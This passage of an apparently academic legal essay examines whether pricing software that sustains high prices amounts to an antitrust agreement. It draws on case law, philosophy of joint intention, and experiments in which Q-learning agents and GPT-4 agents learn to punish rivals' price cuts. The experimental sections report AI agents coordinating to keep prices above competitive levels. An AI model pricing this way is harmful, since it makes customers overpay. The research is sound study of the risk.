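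Action against self-interest has a similar weakness, because a firm can have good reason to give up profit now even if its rival hasn't promised to follow. Suppose A and B are both pricing low and earning 6 a week each. If A alone raises its price, it earns 2 that week, which is 4 less than before. If B follows the next week and both stay high, A then earns 10 a week, which is 4 more than before. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth 36 today. If A plans to go back to the low price after one week should B not follow, raising its price is worthwhile as long as B's chance of following is at least one in nine.

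Zheng gives motive no weight in proving a tacit agreement, because firms normally do what they have a motive to do. He counts action against self-interest as evidence only if the firms knew the conduct was against their interests, since otherwise nobody would have read it as a message.

Other evidence does help to separate agreement from interdependence. One example is a firm secretly giving rivals its confidential prices, which it doesn't need to do to watch the market. An abrupt break with past practice can also help. In *Toys "R" Us* (2000), toy makers that had sold to warehouse clubs for years all stopped doing so. An abrupt change may be less informative when software sets the prices, because installing a new agent could change a firm's pricing overnight for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

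### Two questions about independence

Courts often ask whether a firm acted "independently", and the word can refer to two hypothetical situations. In one, there is no agreement, but rivals still see and respond to the firm's prices. In the other, rivals never respond to anything the firm does.

Suppose A and B have each adopted the grim trigger, the rule of pricing high until somebody prices low and then pricing low forever. They have never communicated, and the discount factor is again 0.9. A earns 10 a week by pricing high, for a discounted total of 100. If A undercuts, it earns 15 in the first week and 6 a week afterwards, for a discounted total of 69. A therefore keeps its price high without an agreement, so its conduct passes a test of whether a firm would have acted the same way if nobody had agreed.

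Now suppose that B charges the same price whatever A does. If that price is high, A can undercut it every week and earn a total of 150 instead of 100. If it is low, A does better by pricing low too. Either way, A would abandon the high price, so its conduct fails a test of whether a firm would act the same way if its rival never responded.

The table applies both tests to the three possible histories of a year of matching high prices.

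| History | Same price without an agreement? | Same price if the rival never responded? |
|---|---|---|
| The managers agreed by phone | Uncertain | No |
| Two agents learned to punish price cuts | Yes | No |
| Two mark-up programs ignored each other | Yes | Yes |

The two-seller market has more than one equilibrium, so without the phone call the managers might have reached the high price on their own, or they might have stayed at the low one. The test in *Valspar* resolves this uncertainty in the defendant's favour. If any reasonable firm could have charged the high price without an agreement, the price alone does not prove that there was one, even if most firms would not have reached that price.

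Plaintiffs and defendants can both draw the wrong conclusion by confusing the tests. A plaintiff may show that A would have cut its price if B had not been watching, and conclude that A must have agreed with B, when the evidence shows only that A's pricing was interdependent. A defendant may show that the high price was in A's interest without an agreement, and wrongly conclude that A ignored B. The price was in A's interest only because B would respond.

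Courts have used language that can lead to both mistakes. Many look for conduct that would be against each firm's interest if it were "acting alone", which could mean acting without an agreement or acting as if there were no rivals to respond. On the second reading, nearly every case of tacit collusion would count as evidence of an agreement.

### A dinner and a fare database

In *United States v. Foley* (1979), rivals said very little. Estate agents wanted to raise their commission from 6 to 7 percent but feared losing business to firms that stayed at 6. One firm had already tried and had to give up when the others did not follow.

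Foley, one of the agents, invited competitors to dinner. He told them that his firm was in serious financial trouble, that it was going to 7 percent, and that he did not care what the others did. Witnesses disagreed about what was said next, but a jury could find that every firm said or gave the impression that it would do the same. Someone also mentioned the earlier failed attempt. One guest objected that they should not be discussing rates, because his firm was always the first to be investigated.

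Over the following months, each firm began to take many listings at 7 percent. When one firm took some listings at 6 percent, Foley phoned it and said that nobody would get 7 unless they all stuck to it. The Fourth Circuit upheld the criminal convictions even though nobody at the dinner had promised anything.

Page treats *Foley* as a model of tacit agreement. The real estate agents stated their intentions in words and accepted each other's proposals by raising their rates. The dinner also removed much of the risk that had defeated the earlier attempt. In the two-seller example, this would be like A learning, before it gives up any sales, that B will probably follow.

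Eight airlines allegedly achieved something similar without meeting. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) sets out the government's case against them and the company they used to distribute fares. An airline could file a fare with a "first ticket date", the future date when it would supposedly go on sale. It could also attach footnote codes, which rivals' computers could search for but travel agents could not see.

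According to the Department, an airline proposed an increase by filing higher fares with a first ticket date some weeks away. A rival that agreed filed the same fares and date, while one that wanted something different filed a counterproposal. The airlines kept postponing the date until all the important ones had agreed. They lost no passengers in the meantime because the higher fares were not yet on sale.

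In one exchange in April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discounts to all its flights on the route. American wanted Delta to limit them again, so it matched Delta's fares but set them to expire within days. It also filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same footnote code and expiry date. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. The Department says the exchange raised the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago by up to $138 for many travellers.

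The Department claimed to have found more than fifty such agreements. It also argued that the dates were of little use to customers because they were wrong 54 percent of the time. The airlines settled without admitting these claims, so the case never went to trial.

The settlement banned first ticket dates and limited the use of footnote codes, but it expressly let each airline consider its rivals' public fares. An airline could still raise a real fare and withdraw it if nobody followed, but it risked losing passengers while it waited. For A, that loss was the 4 it gave up by raising its price alone, and a first ticket date reduces it to zero.

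Pricing agents weaken this distinction. A program can test whether a rival will follow by raising a real price for one minute and then lowering it again, which costs almost nothing.

### Competing definitions of tacit agreement

In 1962, Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, gave the main argument against prohibiting interdependent pricing. He accepted that the word "agreement" could describe it. But he argued that a seller with few rivals behaves just as rationally as a seller with many, because both set their prices in light of the facts, including their rivals' likely reactions.

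Turner also thought that courts had no workable remedy. Ordering a firm to ignore its rivals' reactions would require it to behave irrationally. Ordering it to price at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, would make the courts price regulators. Breaking up the firms would amount to admitting that the problem was market structure.

The remedy argument is the stronger of the two, but it concerns whether courts should punish interdependent pricing. Zheng rightly objects that it does not settle whether such pricing is an agreement. The argument may also be weaker for software, because a court could order a firm to remove rivals' prices from its program's inputs. This is one reason some scholars treat certain choices of algorithm as avoidable acts.

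Posner long took the opposite view. He compared tacit collusion to a newspaper advertisement that offers $10 for a lost dog, which someone can accept by returning the dog without saying anything. Similarly, a seller who cuts output makes an offer that rivals accept by cutting theirs. Posner warned that this reasoning, taken too far, could make an ordinary response to higher costs look like an agreement, because when everyone's costs rise, each firm considers how the others will respond before it raises its price. In 2014, he conceded that he had not given enough weight to Turner's doubts about a remedy.

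Louis Kaplow, another law professor, argues that "meeting of the minds" easily covers sellers who coordinate by working out how their rivals will react. He would have the law focus on detecting harmful coordination and finding remedies that work. The courts have rejected this approach, but under it, proof that two learning agents punish each other's price cuts would nearly establish an agreement, because agreement and coordination would be almost the same thing.

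At the other extreme, Robert Bork wanted section 1 to cover only explicit agreements, partly because he doubted that firms could often coordinate without them. That doubt was about what sellers can do, so it might not hold for sellers that use learning software.

Page takes a middle position, defining a tacit agreement as communication about intentions followed by conduct that fits it. The communication must have no significant benefit for customers. Private statements about future prices are the strongest evidence, and public statements about current prices are the weakest. A public announcement can be effectively private if only rivals have a use for it, as with the airlines' footnote codes.

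The steel industry of the early twentieth century shows how this definition applies. Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, held dinners at which producers took turns stating the prices they intended to charge but took care to make no promises. A court found this equivalent to an agreement. Makers of steel rails kept their price at $28 for years without comparable meetings, because they feared another price war. Page counts the dinners as a tacit agreement and the rail price as lawful tacit collusion, although customers may have overpaid in both markets.

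Page's requirement has practical advantages. A court can forbid a dinner much more easily than it can forbid a firm to think about its rivals. Communication also affects prices. In the experiments Page cites, sellers who could talk earned higher profits, while those who couldn't rarely kept prices high unless there were only two sellers and both were very experienced. But his definition excludes two learning agents that only post current prices on public websites, even if they coordinate as well as the guests at Gary's dinners.

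Zheng objects that Page's test for agreement depends on whether the firms' messages helped customers and ignores whether the firms meant to conspire. He accepts that a message with no benefit to anyone else is evidence of intent to conspire, but he would base the test on the intent itself. He would find a tacit agreement when each party has constructive knowledge of the other's intent to conspire, meaning that a reasonable person in its position would have known of it. The message, which can be an action, must be likely to reach the rival, and its content, timing or manner must be odd enough that a reasonable person would take it as an invitation to conspire or an acceptance of one.

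His main example is a German auction of ten blocks of radio spectrum, in which each new bid had to beat the last by at least 10 percent. Firm A bid 20 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 18.18 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10 percent to 18.18 gives 19.998, so a rival could take the second group for 20 million. Firm B did that and left the first group alone, and the bidding stopped.

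Zheng thinks a court would probably read A's strange number as an offer. B's bid is harder to interpret, because B might have had a limited budget or needed only five blocks. He would treat the bid as an acceptance only with proof that a reasonable person in A's position would have known that B could afford all ten blocks and had a use for them.

This definition is closer to contract law than Page's because it resembles the Restatement's "reason to know". It still excludes most pricing by learning agents. Each agent's prices reach the others, but ordinary price changes are also meant for customers and may reflect changes in cost or demand. A random experiment could explain even a sudden price spike at three in the morning. Because Zheng requires proof that rules out such explanations, a plaintiff with only price data would face much the same difficulty as under *Matsushita*.

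### The European concerted practice

European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement. Contacts like Foley's dinner are easier to deal with under this rule because it doesn't require an offer and an acceptance. The rule helps much less when the only evidence is prices. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Commission relied on pulp producers' announcements of similar prices, made at about the same time before each quarter. The Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation for it. Experts appointed by the Court found another explanation, which was that buyers wanted the early announcements and news of prices travelled quickly in that market.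 The standard is close to the one in *The Aramis*, where a possible innocent explanation was enough to defeat an implied contract. If two pricing agents could plausibly have learned to charge the high price independently, their matching prices would not prove a concerted practice either.

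## What a shared understanding requires, and whose it would be

The Supreme Court has described an agreement as a meeting of minds and, in *Monsanto*, as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". It has not explained how an agreement in either sense differs from two sellers each knowing how the other will react. Philosophers have studied that difference for decades, mostly using examples about roads, boats and walks.

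### Convention, intention and commitment

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis set out to show that people can have a convention without ever agreeing to it. Language was the hard case, since the first speakers could hardly have agreed beforehand on what words would mean.

On Lewis's account, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if nearly everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. Each person also wants the others to follow it, and some alternative would have worked if everyone had followed that instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Nobody has to think through the whole chain. A public fact, such as a road full of cars keeping right, gives each driver reason to expect the others to keep right and to think that they can see the same thing.

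Drivers who keep right have a convention and don't need an agreement. Even if the traffic laws lapsed, each driver would want to keep right as long as the others did.

For sellers A and B, the grim trigger has this structure, but the high price by itself does not, because if B prices high, A would rather price low. If both sellers are patient enough, each does best by following the grim trigger while the other follows it, and each is better off if the other keeps to it. Pricing low for ever is not the alternative that Lewis requires, because a seller who prices low would prefer its rival to price high. But the sellers could take turns, with one pricing low and the other high each week, and both pricing low for ever after any departure. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, that scheme is worth about 88 to the seller whose turn it is to price low and 82 to the other, compared with 60 to each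 from low prices for ever. Each seller would keep to the scheme and want the other to do the same.

A rule that keeps prices high can be the content of a convention. Two simple learning agents still don't have a convention, because they lack the expectations it requires. Each agent's eight profit estimates reflect the other's past responses, but none concerns what the other expects. The managers can't supply those expectations, because neither knows there is a second agent.

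Thomas Schelling had already asked how people choose among several possible conventions when they can't talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported an informal survey that asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if nothing had been arranged. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These are focal points, options that stand out enough that each person expects the other to expect them. A round number or a manufacturer's suggested price could be a focal point for two managers who have never spoken.

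Focal points help to explain why sellers reach one equilibrium and not another, which the theory of repeated games does not settle. They depend on each seller guessing what the others will guess, whereas a reinforcement learner finds its price by trial and error, without making such guesses. A language-model agent might well use focal points, since it learned from text by people who find the same numbers obvious. Two such agents could then match prices from the first day without an agreement.

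In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote that two men row a boat "by an agreement or convention", although they have promised each other nothing. Later philosophers distinguished agreement from convention.

On Michael Bratman's account, two rowers share an intention to cross a lake when each intends that they cross it together, partly through the other's intention. Their plans must also fit together, for example by heading for the same shore, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. Bratman contrasts the rowers with two strangers who happen to walk side by side down Fifth Avenue. The strangers knowingly adjust to each other to avoid a collision, but they are not walking together. Two sellers, A and B, who keep prices up for fear of each other's response are like the strangers. A would price the same way even if B's pricing rule were the result of a programming error, because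 A relies only on B's response, whatever B intends.

Margaret Gilbert thinks that acting together requires a joint commitment. In "Walking Together" (1990), she argues that two people who have openly shown that they are ready to walk together are bound as a pair. Neither can call off the walk alone, and either may rebuke the other for wandering away. She thinks everyday agreements are joint commitments too. If two people are rowing across a lake together and one stops halfway, that person owes the other an explanation. People would also complain about a driver who drifts to the left, but because of the danger rather than a broken commitment.

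When Foley, the estate agent, phoned the firm that had gone back to taking listings at 6 percent, he made the kind of rebuke Gilbert describes. A learning agent's response to a price cut only resembles a rebuke, because nothing in the program represents the cut as a wrong.

The table applies the accounts to drivers, to rowers who set out together, and to two simple learning agents that punish each other's price cuts.

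| | Drivers | Rowers | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable because each responds to the other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convention (Lewis) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared intention (Bratman) | No | Yes | No |
| Joint commitment (Gilbert) | Disputed | Yes | No |

The disputed entry reflects Gilbert's disagreement with Lewis. She thinks that social conventions themselves rest on a joint commitment to a rule.

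Antitrust law already requires more than a convention for an agreement. The steel-rail makers each feared a price war and could see that the others feared it too. That is close to common knowledge, yet Page counts their price as lawful. Kaplow would require roughly what Lewis requires for a convention. "Conscious commitment" suggests something closer to Gilbert's account, which requires people to show openly that they are ready to commit together, much as Page requires communication. Two simple learning agents would meet even Kaplow's requirement only if responding to each other counts as "understanding", which it does not in Lewis's sense.

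### Whether an agent needs a mind

In contract law, agreement may not depend on what the agents expect. Applying the objective theory, the court in Lucy v. Zehmer made Zehmer sell his farm because he appeared to mean his offer, whatever he privately thought. If courts don't look for inner assent in people, it seems arbitrary to demand it from software. A program that accepts an order gives the customer the same outward sign as a clerk would.

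American legislatures have taken this view of ordinary sales. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Its section 14, enacted by the Massachusetts Legislature as *Section 14*, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The section keeps the "reason to know" condition only when a person deals with a program, as in an online purchase. The person must then know or have reason to know that their actions will cause the program to complete the deal.

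The Act still requires intention. Its drafters explained that this intention comes from programming and using the machine, so it belongs to people and exists before the contract does. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that the Act applies only between parties who have each agreed to do business electronically. Sellers A and B have agreed to that with their customers, but not with each other.

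The reply to the outward-signs argument starts from section 19 of the Restatement, under which conduct shows assent only if someone has reason to know how the other party may read it. Zheng's test doesn't require an actual mind because it is based on what a reasonable person would have known, but a court still has to decide what information that imaginary person has.

A reasonable person in the position of A's manager would see sales reports and have no reason to suspect anything. In the position of A's software, that person would see every price B has ever charged and might notice that B's price falls after A's does. But a price history shows only a tendency, so imagining a reasonable person in the software's place does not make B's prices a form of assent.

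The outward-signs argument is convincing for purchases, because everyone knows in advance what an order means. It is much less convincing for matching prices, which have no such fixed meaning between competitors.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one covers systems whose output is unpredictable as well as those that always give the same output for the same input, so it includes learning agents.

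Under article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed its formation. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. To identify the user, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

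The guide describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to suggest that these systems have either.

The drafters also considered a rule about state of mind. One suggestion was that a person's state of mind could be inferred from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. They left the rule out because legal requirements vary so much, and left the question to judges. The closest provision is article 8, which is optional. It prevents a party from relying on an action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the party knew or should have known that the other side did not expect it.

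If a country enacted the Model Law, A's prices would count as A's acts in its dealings with customers, even if nobody at A foresaw them. This would not settle whether A meant to convey anything to B by them. Article 10 adds that a firm cannot excuse breaking a legal rule solely by pointing to its use of an automated system, but somebody must first show that the firm broke the rule.

### Thirteen trades in Singapore

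In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to find a state of mind behind two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, a trader that continually posts offers to buy and sell. It accounted for about 98 percent of market-making trades there. B2C2 was another market-maker, and one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software.

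The software calculated its prices from the best orders already on the exchange. Boonen realised that it would stop working if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price for selling the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin. He first chose a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin per ether, and finally to 10. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

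On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped posting new orders. By 19 April, so few orders remained that Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers trading with borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

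Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a term makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

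The trial judge, who ruled for B2C2 in 2019, compared the software to a kitchen blender. To find out why a blender did something, one asks the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. For a robot or a trading program, one asks the programmer, who caused it to work as it did. The judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

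Four of the five appeal judges agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen had written in the fallback price knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. They found that he had mainly wanted to keep his software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he had not thought in any detail about how a trade at that price might come about. In any case, the buyers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts.

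The majority added that knowledge acquired after the programming counts too, up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, someone who discovered a mistake could leave the algorithm running to profit from it. This did not help Quoine, because Boonen learned of the problem only the next morning, when he sent an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown".

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented and treated that email as close to decisive. On the majority's approach, a buyer could win only if Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or had believed that every trade at the fallback price would be a mistake. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Any trader would have seen at once that there had been a serious malfunction, as Boonen did. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have allowed Quoine to undo the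 trades because nobody suggested that this would hurt B2C2 or anyone else.

No judge doubted that two programs could form a contract while their owners slept, but both firms had joined an exchange whose rules defined what an order meant. Two dealers whose trading agents keep their spreads wide on the same exchange have contracts with the customers who fill their orders, but the exchange's rules do not treat those orders as promises between the dealers.

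The majority's test also depends on the kind of software. The judges called B2C2's program deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input and did only what its programmer had told it to do. A learning agent can have the first property without the second. Once its learning is switched off, it will always give the same price in the same situation, but nobody told it which price to give. If a programmer writes a fixed rule that matches rivals' prices and responds to any price cut with two weeks of low prices, a court can ask what the rule was for. If a court asks the same about a learning agent, its programmer may truthfully answer that the agent was meant to make a profit.

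Mance's test would be easier to apply to a learning agent, because it asks how people would react if they discovered what the software had done. A reasonable manager who saw two agents punishing each other's price cuts might well recognise coordination. But Mance used hypothetical knowledge to release people from a bargain, and it would be a much bigger step to use it to find that a firm had joined a conspiracy, which can be a crime.

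### The agent, the firm and the developer

In B2C2's case the programmer was also a director, so his state of mind could easily be attributed to the company. A seller that buys its pricing agent from a software company has no such person, and any understanding the agent may have could belong to one of three candidates.

The agent itself is the least likely party to a shared understanding. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's commentary, says American law on responsibility for AI agents is unsettled, but that courts are unlikely to treat the agents as independent legal actors. AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court.

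The understanding is usually attributed to the firm that deploys the agent, and recent developments mostly support this. According to Goryachev's commentary on a 2026 decision in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit placed responsibility for an agent's actions on the person who directed it, though only under the statute and facts before it. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026), which discusses a German ruling on Google's AI-written search summaries, argues that a company should not be able to choose when to honour its AI's statements and when to disown them.

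Businesses can also settle attribution by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. But competing sellers have no contract with each other that could include such terms.

The developer may know more than the deploying firm about what the agent tends to learn. PYMNTS, a trade publication, describes a case in which a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of recruitment software, on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling was preliminary, and it brought in the developer alongside its customers. A developer's knowledge would also not be enough to establish an agreement between A and B if they had bought their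 software from different companies.

These decisions and proposals attribute an agent's acts and statements to the firm using it. If firm A's agent charges 10, A has charged 10. An understanding is harder to attribute because it must exist before the law can assign it to anyone.

### Harrington's argument

Harrington concludes that there is no shared understanding. He starts from the courts' definitions of agreement. American judges speak of a meeting of minds, and European judges speak of a "joint intention" or a "concurrence of wills". Harrington takes these terms to describe the same mental state, a mutual understanding that the firms will restrict competition. Courts also want evidence that the firms reached this understanding through some overt act of communication.

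Learning agents that see only prices, sales and other market data provide no such evidence. Harrington grants that the rules of evidence could change, and so puts more weight on the absence of a shared understanding.

The managers do not have a shared understanding, because each adopted an agent independently and did not foresee that high prices would follow. Harrington thinks this remains true even if each later learns that the other firm also uses an agent. A company can be liable for what its employees do, even when they act against instructions, so it may also be liable for what its software does. But the software would then need to have the understanding that the managers lack.

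Harrington argues that it does not, using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to return correct answers without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Pricing agents could likewise exchange data and coordinate their prices without understanding that they were doing so.

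Besides understanding its own pricing, A's agent would have to understand that B's agent is pricing high on the understanding that A's will do the same. This takes a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. If neither the managers nor the agents have a mutual understanding, the firms have no agreement and have not broken section 1.

The argument depends least on its most famous step, the Chinese Room. Many philosophers reply that the man following the rule book is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. A court can decide a case about simple learners without settling this dispute, because they have no representation of a rival's thinking and so lack a mutual understanding under any philosophical theory of mind.

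Language-model agents challenge the argument more strongly. One might write in its notes that the competitor is keeping its price up because the competitor expects the same in return. The note has the content Harrington's last requirement calls for, whether or not the model understands it in Searle's sense. For the understanding to be mutual, B's agent would need a matching thought, and each agent would need some basis for attributing that thought to the other, which prices alone do little to provide.

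Harrington's first step is also disputable. Antitrust law borrowed the phrase "meeting of minds" from contract law. If it also borrowed contract law's objective theory, a court would ask what the firms' conduct conveyed and could ignore what anyone understood. Harrington's conclusion would probably still hold, because learned price responses do not convey a commitment either.

Some lawyers reject the conclusion. Harrington quotes a 2017 article by Gosselin and colleagues, who argue that software is always the product of its programmers, and that they can write it to comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington answers that compliance means avoiding the kinds of communication the law forbids to human managers, so an agent that coordinates only through its prices already complies. The Department of Justice took a similar position in a 2017 paper, stating that competitors who independently adopt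 the same pricing algorithm are unlikely to be liable, even if this makes interdependent pricing more likely. Harrington therefore proposes new law that would prohibit certain pricing algorithms.

### A manager who leaves the agent running

The argument assumes that the managers don't know what their agents are doing. Suppose instead that A's manager tests A's software and finds that it answers any price cut by B with low prices. The manager then sees in the early records that B's software answers A's cuts the same way, is pleased, and changes nothing.

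From that day, A can no longer say that nobody foresaw the high prices. The Singapore majority would take this knowledge into account, because it considered what the person running an algorithm learned after it was programmed. A's agent also sets a new price every week, so the manager knowingly lets each later price stand. These facts make it fairly easy to attribute the strategy to A.

The manager's knowledge does not establish an agreement. Human managers in markets with few sellers have always known the same thing, and pricing high because of it is lawful conscious parallelism.

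If B's manager separately makes the same discovery, both firms are in that position, but neither manager knows that the other has noticed. Suppose they then find out, perhaps because a trade magazine interviews them both about their software. Each now knows the pattern, knows that the other knows it, and expects the other not to disrupt it. They have what Lewis would call a convention, as the rail makers arguably did, but under current American law that is not enough for an agreement.

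Leaving the software running is unlikely to create a shared understanding. B cannot tell whether A's manager has approved the pattern or never checked for it, so under the objective theory the manager's inaction is a poor sign of assent. The inaction would be easier to interpret if the manager had announced that A had reviewed how its software answers discounts and would keep it as long as competitors kept theirs. But a court could then apply Page's or Zheng's test to the announcement itself.

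Firms may respond by telling their managers not to look at the test results. The Singapore Court of Appeal treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, so under a similar rule a manager who avoided the results would be no better off than one who read them. Neither manager would be any closer to an agreement with B, because the results could show only how B's software responds.

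## Learning agents that hold prices up by reward and punishment

Harrington's view that learning agents share no understanding is partly a claim about what they learn, which researchers can test by letting such agents compete in a simulated market and examining the results. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear evidence that pricing agents can learn on their own to punish a rival's price cuts. Its agents used Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning.

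### How a Q-learning agent sets a price

A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a state, meaning a situation the agent can recognise, and each column is an action, here a price it can charge. The state is usually the prices all sellers charged in the last period. The number in a cell, written Q(s, p), estimates the total discounted profit from charging price p in state s and then always choosing the price with the highest estimate. The simple learner described earlier has eight estimates, in a table of four rows and two columns.

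Each period, the agent finds the row for the current state and usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, so that it also learns about prices that look bad. It then earns its profit, sees what the rival charged, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [π + d · max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, s′ is the new state, max Q(s′, p′) is the highest estimate in the new state's row, and d is the discount factor, as before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one period's experience moves the old estimate.

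Suppose seller A uses this formula with d = 0.9 and α = 0.15, and both sellers priced high last week. In the row for that state, A's estimates are 100 for the high price and 105 for the low one, so A prices low and earns 15. The new state is "A low, B high". B has usually priced low after such weeks, and A's best estimate in that row has fallen to 60. A therefore changes its 105 estimate to 0.85 × 105 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.9 × 60), or 99.6. This is below the 100 for the high price, so the next time both sellers have priced high, A will normally price high again.

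A has learned not to undercut, but its table contains nothing about B's aims or expectations. B's responses affected the table only by reducing the profits that followed A's price cuts. If customers had reacted to A's discounts by buying less the week after, A could have learned the same behavior.

### A forced price cut

In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two agents sold slightly different products and chose among 15 prices. Each remembered both prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. The agents began by pricing at random and experimented less over time. They still chose about two prices in three at random after 100,000 periods, but fewer than one in fifty after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each of which ended when neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

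They measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit here means profit in the one-period equilibrium, and monopoly profit is what each seller would earn if one owner set both prices. The average gain was 0.85. In the example of sellers A and B, where competitive profit is 6 and monopoly profit is 10, that gain would mean a profit of 9.4 a week. The gain stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 when the researchers varied how fast the agents learned and how much they experimented.

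A high profit gain doesn't prove coordination, since two agents that had not learned to undercut each other would also earn high profits. But most of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the agents' memory, which left them unable to punish undercutting. The gain also fell to 0.16 when the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35. In about half of the main sessions, each agent was responding to the other in the most profitable way, and in the rest the agents gave up very little profit.

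A forced-deviation test provides more direct evidence. Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one agent to undercut for a single period while the other continued to follow its learned rule. In this market each unit costs 1 to produce, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. When both agents had settled at 1.78, the rival responded to the forced cut by lowering its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, and the punishment usually ended within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the undercutter's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average.

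No pair of agents learned the grim trigger. Because the agents experiment at random, one would soon have undercut the other by accident, and the grim trigger would then have left both stuck at low prices.

The punishment was mild, and it may have been just the ordinary selfish response, which Dorner doubts is punishment. The undercutter's next price was also around 1.55. Under the market's demand formula, a seller who cared only about the current period would have responded with a price of about 1.51, but the rival lowered its price only to 1.54. The case for coordination therefore also depends on how the agents behaved before the forced cut, when each passed up the immediate profit from undercutting a rival at 1.78.

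Together, the restraint and the response show that the agents were coordinating, unlike the two mark-up programs described earlier.

After a small forced price cut, the undercutting agent lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, although its rival had not yet responded. This means only that a low price had the highest estimate in the agent's row for "I priced low and my rival priced high". Calvano and colleagues find it tempting to say that the agent was taking part in its own punishment, since the same behavior in a person might look like accepting a penalty for breaking a deal.

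Other details fit poorly with a promise not to undercut. The researchers mapped one session in full and found that any departure from the settled prices first sent both prices down. Even a price rise had this effect, though a seller enforcing such a promise would have no reason to punish one. The agents had learned to treat one pair of prices as safe and to price low for a while after any other pair.

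Once prices settled, both agents charged the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In 37 percent they charged constant but different prices, and in the rest their prices moved through a repeating cycle. Someone who looked only for identical prices would miss most of this coordination.

### GPT-4 and the fear of price wars

A language-model agent can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice periods, and it writes down its reasons. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each period, the model received its production cost, its notes from the previous period, and a record of prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The researchers did not tell it how demand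 worked or that its competitor was software.

They compared two instructions and ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The first added a reminder not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

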